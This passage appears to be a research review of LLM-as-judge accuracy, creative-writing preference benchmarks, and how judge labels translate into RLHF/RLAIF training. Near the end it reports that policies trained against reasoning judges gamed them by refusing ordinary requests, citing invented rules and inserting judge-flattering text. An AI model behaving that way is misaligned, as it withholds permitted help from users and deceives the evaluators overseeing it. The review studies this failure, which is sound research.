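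### Reasoning about creative writing

Creative writing is a more direct test of taste. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. LitBench's test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the story with clearly more votes in each pair counts as the better one.

The researchers trained two kinds of generative judge on another 43,827 pairs. One answered "A" or "B" directly, while the other first wrote a rationale in the style of examples by GPT-4.1. The direct judge agreed with the votes about 78% of the time, and the one that wrote a rationale agreed 72% of the time. The difference is nearly five unpaired standard errors, but the true error is somewhat larger because some stories appear in several pairs.

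In the LitBench experiment, teaching a judge to reason by imitating GPT-4.1's comments on stories reduced agreement. This supports the idea that reasoning helps less with taste, but the training method could also explain the loss. A judge trained this way may do badly when it has to rely on its own comments, as Chiang and colleagues found with rationales by GPT-4. A judge trained on its own rationales might do better.

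Fein and colleagues also found that verdicts were correct 14.8% more often when the explanation discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanation made little difference. Discussing the plot may not be the cause. In some pairs, one story may have an obviously better plot, which would make the pair easier to judge and give the judge more to say about the plot.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs covering fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and other genres. Twenty language models wrote the responses. The researchers removed responses with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit for publication). The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored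 the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

The researchers tested seven reward models. Four return only a number, while the three RM-R1 models reason in writing first.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
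| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

*Beyond Correctness* compares RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 81.8% with an average of 52.7% for the models that don't reason, and concludes that judging taste may require intermediate reasoning. But 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The three reasoning models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, and another 7B reasoning model scored only 56.8% in English. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B shows that a judge that reasons can predict these annotators' tastes well, but reasoning alone cannot explain its lead over the other reasoning models, and its training probably matters too.

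The researchers also tested 14 prompted language models, which averaged 53.9%. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% in English. Thinking models, including Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, had no advantage over the others. All the judges had to justify their choice, so the comparison is between extended reasoning and a shorter explanation, not between reasoning and a direct verdict.

Disagreement among the annotators does not explain such low scores. At least two of three annotators chose each label, so a random one of the three agrees with it at least 67% of the time. That figure is inflated because the annotators' own votes determined the labels, but it is well above the average judge's 53.9%.

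The benchmark still contains some clues unrelated to taste. The preferred English responses vary much more in length than the rejected ones, with standard deviations of 1,802 and 593. A reward model could exploit this pattern without assessing the writing, for example by favoring unusually long responses.

### Whether size helps on matters of taste

Studies of reward models give some evidence that size helps less with taste than with checkable answers. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. Larger models did better on questions with definite answers and at identifying deceptive responses, but accuracy on tests of subjective preference showed no trend with size.

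The labels in those subjective tests came from a limited number of people or AI models. A larger model might learn what forum users generally like and still fail to predict the choices of a few raters with unusual preferences. *WorldPM* also trained its models on preferences, so its results may not apply to a judge that is only prompted.

Subramanian's results on MT-Bench show a similar pattern among judges that did not reason. On 313 pairs with human votes, Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.5% and GPT-5.6 scored 83.1%. The 1.6-point gap is within sampling error, while on JudgeBench GPT-5.6 led by 18.8 points. The 14 decision models differed by only 6 points on the human votes, compared with 18 on JudgeBench. Many MT-Bench pairs may be too easy to show the advantage of a stronger judge.

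Size mattered on LitBench, at least for prompted judges. Small open models scored 56–60%, while leading commercial models scored about 70% or slightly higher, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest at 73%. Among the judges that Fein and colleagues trained to answer directly, models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. The judges they trained to write rationales scored lower than these at small sizes but rose to 74% as size increased. A larger judge may write more useful rationales, or it may be better at ignoring poor ones.

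Even small judges trained on LitBench's votes did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was only prompted. This fits the simple model with weights, since thousands of examples of what Reddit readers like can help a judge more than a larger model's general ability. On Lee and colleagues' summaries, by contrast, using a larger model raised agreement by 15 points, perhaps because raters objected to definite faults that a larger model was better at noticing.

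*Beyond Correctness* also claims that size doesn't help, but its evidence is weak. It compares Skywork's 27B reward model with 8B models. The 27B model's English results are identical to AceMath-7B's in seven of eight genres and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the English figure for the 27B model is unreliable. The Chinese results show no benefit from size, but Skywork's 8B and 27B models come from different families.

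The RM-R1-DeepSeek models allow a better comparison. Going from 7B to 14B raised accuracy by 5.7 points in English (about three unpaired standard errors) and 12.3 in Chinese (about four), so size can help a reasoning model predict taste. *Beyond Correctness* also says the larger model is more consistent across genres, but it compares the smaller model's Chinese results with the larger one's English results. Within Chinese, the larger model varied more between genres.

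### Predicting how people divide

On a matter of taste, a judge may need to predict what share of people will prefer each response, not just which one most people will choose. If 55% of people prefer response A, a judge that picks A is correct, but one that gives A a probability of 0.99 is not. In Wang and colleagues' tests, writing a rationale made GPT-4o better at picking the majority's choice but worse at predicting how people's preferences were split.

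Maia Polo and colleagues model this division with a hidden preference score, Zʰ, for each pair. A high score means that people tend to prefer response B. Two cutoffs, α₁ and α₂, determine how often they choose each verdict:

P(A wins) = σ(α₁ − Zʰ)

P(tie) = σ(α₂ − Zʰ) − σ(α₁ − Zʰ)

P(B wins) = 1 − σ(α₂ − Zʰ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If the cutoffs are −0.5 and 0.5, a pair's score of 0 means that 38% of people choose A, 38% choose B and 24% call a tie. A score of 2 means that about 82% choose B.

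The judge has its own score, Zˡ, which may depend on features that influence it more or less than they influence people:

Zˡ = βZʰ + γ · X

X contains features such as length, formatting or tone, and γ measures how much each one shifts the judge's score away from people's preferences. With a fairly small set of human labels, a researcher can estimate β and γ and calculate a corrected score, (Zˡ − γ · X)/β. Suppose β is 1, B is one unit longer than A, and each extra unit of length adds 0.8 to the judge's score. If the judge's score is 0.6, which favors B, the corrected score is −0.2, which means that people slightly prefer A.

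This method treats a preference as a bias only if the judge and people differ on it. If people like detailed answers as much as the judge does, removing the judge's preference for detail would reduce its agreement with them. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on six judges and two sets of human labels, one from Chatbot Arena. The method brought the judges' choices and probabilities closer to the human ratings.

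When a judge reasons, the researchers sample several rationales and count how often each verdict occurs. But the rationales all come from one model, and their variation isn't guaranteed to resemble the variation between people, though the human labels connect the two.

### Whose preferences the labels record

Preference labels come from particular people. On WritingPreferenceBench, four annotators scored the English responses and seven scored the Chinese ones, after eight hours of training in a shared set of standards. A judge's 81.8% score in English therefore measures how well it predicts those four annotators' judgments. Their standards also affect *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the benchmark's response pairs.

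LitBench records the preferences of a very different group. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humor, and that some of the jokes were close to obscene. An annotator deciding whether a story is fit for publication might score such stories quite differently. A judge could do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on the other without being better or worse at judging stories in general.

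Votes also depend on posting time, since a story posted early has longer to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the story posted later had more votes. They also balanced the pairs by length, because readers had favored the longer story in 65% of them. Both steps mattered. A reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time never got much above 65% accuracy on the test set. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the length correction, leveled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

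There is some evidence that other people share Reddit readers' taste. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a reward model trained on LitBench picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers from the US and UK compared the two, they generally preferred the one the reward model had ranked higher. But choosing between the best and worst of 64 stories is an easy test, and people from these two countries may have much in common with Reddit's readers.

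The English and Chinese halves of WritingPreferenceBench cannot show how far tastes differ between cultures, because the two groups of annotators judged different texts. Most of the reward models did better in English, but differences in language, prompts and pair difficulty may all have contributed.

The results for individual genres are even less certain. *Beyond Correctness* highlights AceMath-7B's score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry, compared with 81.8% for Skywork's 27B model. These scores equal 2/11 and 9/11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of 1/11, so the genre probably has only about 11 pairs. Random guessing would do as badly as AceMath about once in 30 attempts, and the paper reports over 100 such genre scores.

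A developer should collect labels from the people who will use the system, with enough from each group to measure the judge's agreement with that group separately. Overall agreement can be high even when the judge predicts one group's preferences poorly. For example, if a judge agrees with 90% of the labels from one group and 60% of those from another, and the first group provides 80% of the labels, overall agreement is 84%.

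### Giving the judge the raters' reasons

If a judge lacks information about what raters value, the raters' reasons for their ratings could supply it. Few datasets record those reasons, because explaining a rating takes much longer than giving one. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes inferring the reasons from the ratings.

In one method, researchers give a thinking model the text and the annotators' instructions, and have it reason and give a rating several times. They keep only the attempts whose rating matches the human rater's, and use the first of these as a stand-in for that rater's reasoning. In one example, the model rates a story about a tired man, a genie and a sudden storm 2 out of 5 for engagement. It writes that the imagery is vivid but the changes of scene are hard to follow.

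Zhang and colleagues train open models to write the inferred reasoning before giving a rating. For commercial models that they cannot train, they use the reasoning to write clearer instructions. They have a language model summarize 10 examples for each rating level into a step-by-step procedure. They then collect short criticisms from 50 examples per level, group similar ones, and use the most typical to describe what each rating means.

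The original instructions for one dataset define a complexity score of 1 as a "very simple" story with no elaborate elements, and a score of 5 as "highly complex and elaborate throughout". Under the new instructions, the judge should consider how well a story develops and connects its characters, events and themes. The judge should also give a higher complexity score to a story that tries to explore several layers of ideas, even if it doesn't fully succeed. In the earlier model, such a rule gives the judge information about the raters' weights.

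Zhang and colleagues report that both methods significantly improved agreement with people on several datasets. The new instructions also made different language models agree more with one another. That makes ratings easier to reproduce, but the models could agree on a standard that people don't share.

When a model's rating matches a person's, that is only weak evidence that the two reasoned alike. On a 5-point scale, a model that guessed at random would match the human rating at least once in eight attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The method can therefore produce a plausible reason for almost any rating, including one that the annotator gave by mistake. If no attempt matches, the method discards the example, which may remove the cases where people's judgments differ most from the model's.

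It is especially important to compare this method with training on the same ratings alone, because on LitBench a judge trained only on readers' choices did better than one that also learned to write rationales. Zhang and colleagues' filter may lead to a different result, because it discards reasoning that leads to the wrong rating. Another option is to train judges with critiques written by people, as *EnGRICH* (2026) does. Its tests include LitBench, so they could help show whether people's own reasons are more useful than reasons a model infers for them.

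## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Studies of judges usually measure agreement or accuracy on a fixed set of responses. A developer who trains on the labels cares more about whether the trained model gives better answers, and better labels don't guarantee that. Lee and colleagues found that a 2-point gain in agreement led to summaries that people preferred, while a 15-point loss made little measurable difference.

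### Where a gain in agreement can be lost

In RLAIF, the judge's labels usually affect the policy only through a reward model. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives response 1 a probability of p, and the reward model gives the two responses scores of r₁ and r₂, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

When the two scores start out equal, training pushes them apart with a strength of p − 0.5, where p is the label. The strength is therefore 0.45 for a label of 0.95 and only 0.02 for a label of 0.52. Both labels count equally toward agreement, although a wrong label of 0.52 does almost no harm.

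The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose one judge is wrong on 24% of pairs at random, while another is wrong on 22%, always because it prefers the longer response. The second judge has higher agreement, but a reward model will learn its preference for length and pass it on to the policy, whereas random mistakes can average out over many pairs.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximize the average of

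(1 − β) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the KL term, as in GRPO, keeps the policy, π, close to the starting model, π₀. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones in the labeled pairs, so the reward model may become less accurate on them. Lee and colleagues call this problem "staleness".

### Results from Lee and colleagues' policies

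Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three models, as both the policy and the reward model. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, before reinforcement learning. Three people ranked each set of summaries, and the win rate is how often they preferred one policy's summary to another's.

The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI labels compared with 132. The researchers therefore also estimated the win rate for summaries of equal length, using logistic regression. Reward model accuracy in the table is the share of held-out human preferences that the reward model ranks correctly. Where a cell has two figures, the paper reports two comparisons for that kind of label.

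| Source of the labels | Label agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over baseline | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt and rationale | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| PaLM 2 L, short prompt, no rationale | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt and rationale | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| People | – | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |

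When raters directly compared the two policies trained on PaLM 2 L's labels, they preferred the one whose labels were 78.0% accurate 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Yet its reward model was 3.7 points less accurate than the other policy's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is for training.

Replacing PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the judge lowered the win rate only from 71% to 68% (p = 0.07), and after the length correction both policies won 59% of the time. The soft labels may explain why the drop was small. PaLM 2 XS often chose the same position after the two responses were swapped, and averaging these contradictory verdicts can produce a label near 0.5, which hardly affects the reward model.

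*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also reports that the judge's size made little difference. In some cases, feedback from OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, produced a better policy than feedback from GPT-4. However, the study evaluated the policies at least partly with GPT-4.

In the dialogue tasks, the more accurate reward model also failed to produce a better policy. For helpfulness, the reward model trained on AI labels was 67.8% accurate and the one trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate, but people liked the two resulting policies about equally. For harmlessness, the accuracies were 69.7% and 72.1%, yet raters considered 88% of the AI-trained policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the other's. The accuracy test favors the reward models trained on human labels because the held-out labels come from the same source as their training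 data.

Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. PaLM 2 XS scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the mean score, weighted by the probability the model gave each score. This policy won 74% of comparisons with the baseline (65% after the length correction). It also won 60% of comparisons (56% after the correction) with the policy whose reward model was trained on PaLM 2 XS's pairwise labels.

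Direct scoring doesn't require training another model on the judge's preferences, and the judge doesn't become outdated in the way that model can. It also removes position bias, since the judge sees one summary at a time. The 62.7% agreement was measured on pairs, so it may understate how well PaLM 2 XS scores individual summaries.

### How much a few training runs can show

Each result in the table comes from one or two comparisons, so chance could account for some of the differences. The p-value of 0.07 for the 3-point gap between PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 XS implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly zero to 6 points. The loss from using the smaller judge could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about as much as the better prompt seemed to gain.

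That interval covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of ratings. Training the same model again on the same labels can produce a different policy, because reinforcement learning samples answers at random. Lee and colleagues also chose each final policy from four saved versions, using a language model's verdicts and their own reading of about a dozen examples.

The repeated comparisons suggest how large the variation can be. The same labeling method gave win rates of 71% and 67%, a wider gap than the one between the two judges. For human labels, the uncorrected win rates were 73% and 74%, but the length-corrected ones were 61% and 67%. The paper doesn't specify whether these differences come from new training runs, new raters or both.

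Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points, so it would have to reach about 5.5 points to be significant. Several runs for each set of labels would be much more informative than more ratings of the same two policies.

The direct comparison between the policies trained with different prompts is stronger evidence, but it probably exaggerates the better policy's lead. The two policies beat the baseline 67% and 63% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models commonly use to turn scores into preferences, the expected win rate between them is

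(0.67/0.33) / [(0.67/0.33) + (0.63/0.37)] ≈ 54%

The measured rate was 59%. After the length correction, it is 55% and the expected rate is still 54%, so the better labels probably gave a modest advantage. But the experiment had only one policy for each prompt, so it cannot show that higher agreement caused the advantage.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it is. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examine this through reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards for a policy's own answers are spread:

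Var(r) = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two answers that the policy samples independently for the same prompt.

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D, which is gibberish. People rank them C, B, A, D, from best to worst. One reward model gives A 0.50, B 0.51, C 0.52 and D −1. It ranks every pair correctly, but it pushes the policy only slightly toward C over A. Another gives A 0.2, B 0, C 1 and D −1. It wrongly ranks A above B, but it pushes the policy much more strongly toward C.

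The size of this push follows from the policy gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters, θ. Leaving out the KL penalty, for one prompt it is

∇ E[r] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where r̄ is the average reward. If all the likely answers earn almost the same reward, every r(x, y) − r̄ is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

Razin and colleagues prove that when reward variance is low, a small gradient cannot grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to one eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The result applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

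They then prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to give a far higher reward to one good answer that the policy sometimes produces. They also show that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since a given policy may never produce the answers that a reward model separates well.

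To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply their variance by 100, so they put the rewards on a common scale. The table shows some of the reward models after this scaling.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
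|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM. After one epoch, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, though these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

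Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, true quality eventually levels off and may fall as the policy exploits the model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In another experiment, training with the public reward model that had the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the policy to improve as much by ArmoRM's measure. No people judged the policies in these experiments.

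Reward variance could help explain the odd result in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Rationales tend to make a judge's probabilities more extreme, and a reward model that fits a label of p exactly gives the two responses scores that differ by log(p/(1 − p)). The difference is 0.85 for a label of 0.70 and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. Labels produced with rationales might create larger differences in reward even though they make the reward model less accurate. But if many of PaLM 2 XS's labels were near 0.5, they should have trained a poor policy under this explanation, yet their policy did almost as well. Lee and colleagues did not report reward variance, so the explanation remains a guess.

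### What benchmark scores predict

Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, because only the ranking matters. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark tended to be better at selecting from a 13B model's answers to mathematics and code problems. Those answers were labelled correct or incorrect, so the result doesn't show that a benchmark can predict which story or summary people will like.

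Benchmark scores are less useful for predicting the results of training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Six reward models had benchmark scores from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on later tests. All six came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Reward models from other families, or trained on different prompts, produced weaker policies even when they scored well on the benchmark and at best-of-N selection.

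*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse trained policies. Further gains at that level may reflect skills that matter little in training. A developer can use a benchmark to reject a very poor reward model, but choosing between two good ones requires testing them on the policy's own answers.

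Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance reward models, for example, ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69%, and those in the middle of the range trained the best policies.

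This is weak evidence for deliberately choosing a less accurate reward model. The researchers scored the policies with three other reward models that were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, about the same as the most accurate ones used for training. No human raters confirmed the ranking. The reward models had also trained for different lengths of time, which could affect the size of their rewards as well as their accuracy. On relevance, the best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, as Razin and colleagues' theory would suggest, but on factuality it gave less variable rewards.

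### Labels that are reliable only for some prompts

A single agreement figure can hide that the labels are nearly useless on one kind of prompt. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare answers to Chinese and English prompts, reasoning first and seeing the answers in both orders. They checked samples of its labels against human judgments, leaving out ties.

| Kind of prompt | Ordinary AI labels | Labels with answer checking |
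|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

The ordinary labels were no more accurate than guessing on multiple-choice questions. The judge tended to reward detail and an appealing style even when the answer was wrong. A model trained on such labels can produce answers that are more pleasant to read while getting more questions wrong.

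In the human evaluation, the policy won more comparisons with its earlier version after training on the ordinary labels, but the share of answers that satisfied the evaluators fell by 4.58 percentage points. The win rate alone would not have shown this fall. Li and colleagues attribute the preference gain mainly to style and the fall in satisfaction to answers being less correct and truthful.

The researchers then changed how they labeled mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. GPT-3.5 first compared each final answer with a known solution, and every correct response ranked above every wrong one. GPT-3.5 then compared the reasoning of the correct responses. Pairs of wrong responses counted as ties and had no effect on the reward model. The change raised the cost of labeling one prompt with nine responses from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan.

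A policy trained on the new labels also won more comparisons with the original, and satisfaction rose by 2.08 points. The test had only 240 prompts, so the two changes in satisfaction amount to 11 fewer satisfactory answers and 5 more, and either could be partly due to chance. The new training set also included 1,000 extra prompts about harmful requests, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, this study used human raters, and its results fit the accuracy figures for each kind of prompt.

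### A better judge or better examples

A stronger judge can seem to improve training when the real problem is that the model first learned from weak examples. Developers usually fine-tune a model on sample answers before reinforcement learning. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many popular datasets used GPT-3.5 to write these samples and the stronger GPT-4 to judge the model's later answers.

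One study compared two ways to use GPT-4 to train a model on the same prompts. In the first, the model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. This usually raised its win rate by more than 10 points over learning from GPT-3.5's answers alone. In the second, the model learned to imitate GPT-4's answers, and it did as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial answers in the first method, its preferences added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

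The evaluation used the same model and prompt that had supplied the preferences. This should favor the policies trained on feedback, which makes the success of imitation more convincing. But the study had no human raters, so it can't show that people would prefer the policies that learned by imitation.

Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to show that even perfect labels can be insufficient. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The student model mostly writes answers around the 40th percentile, and the teacher around the 80th. The student improves after receiving perfect labels on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, but it still does worse than a model that copies the teacher. The labels identify the better answer in each pair, but they contain little information about excellent answers that the student almost never writes.

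The win rate depended much more on which model was trained than on which model's answers were in the training data. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% after learning from comparisons involving its own answers and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. A developer who improves only the judge may therefore see little benefit.

### Training a policy against a judge that reasons

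Thinking judges are often more accurate on benchmarks, so they might also provide better rewards for tasks without checkable answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using an open thinking model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human raters. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b gave to responses. They then trained policies against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

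Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, but two were trained with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives agreement with gpt-oss-120b as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's final score from gpt-oss-120b |
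|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low, after reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low, after reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low, after reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict how well the policies trained with it would score. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than the best 4B judge did, but its policies ended up with low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak score, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the hacking.

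Longer reasoning seemed to help. Among the 8B judges, the one that wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score produced better policies than those that wrote 200 or 43. The extra reasoning takes a lot of computing power because the judge has to score every answer the policy samples. The researchers used as many computers to run the reasoning judges as to train the policies.

The high scores did not mean the answers were good. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text praising the refusal. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against this trick did not solve the problem.

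The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This policy also used text designed to mislead the judge. Only other language models confirmed the gains, and the researchers disagreed with them after reading the outputs.

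The 4B and 8B judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may share its weaknesses. The experiment detects reward hacking when a policy exploits a weakness that only its training judge has, because gpt-oss-120b then gives the policy a low score. If gpt-oss-120b has the same weakness, it will score the policy highly and the reward hacking will go unnoticed. The study therefore shows that reasoning judges can train policies that a stronger judge scores highly, but not that people would prefer those policies.

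The policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues think the improvement sped up when the policies found a strategy for earning high rewards. The earlier, slower improvement may have been real, but no human raters compared versions from that period. A developer training against a judge should save versions throughout the run and have people compare their answers, especially just before and after a sudden rise in reward.
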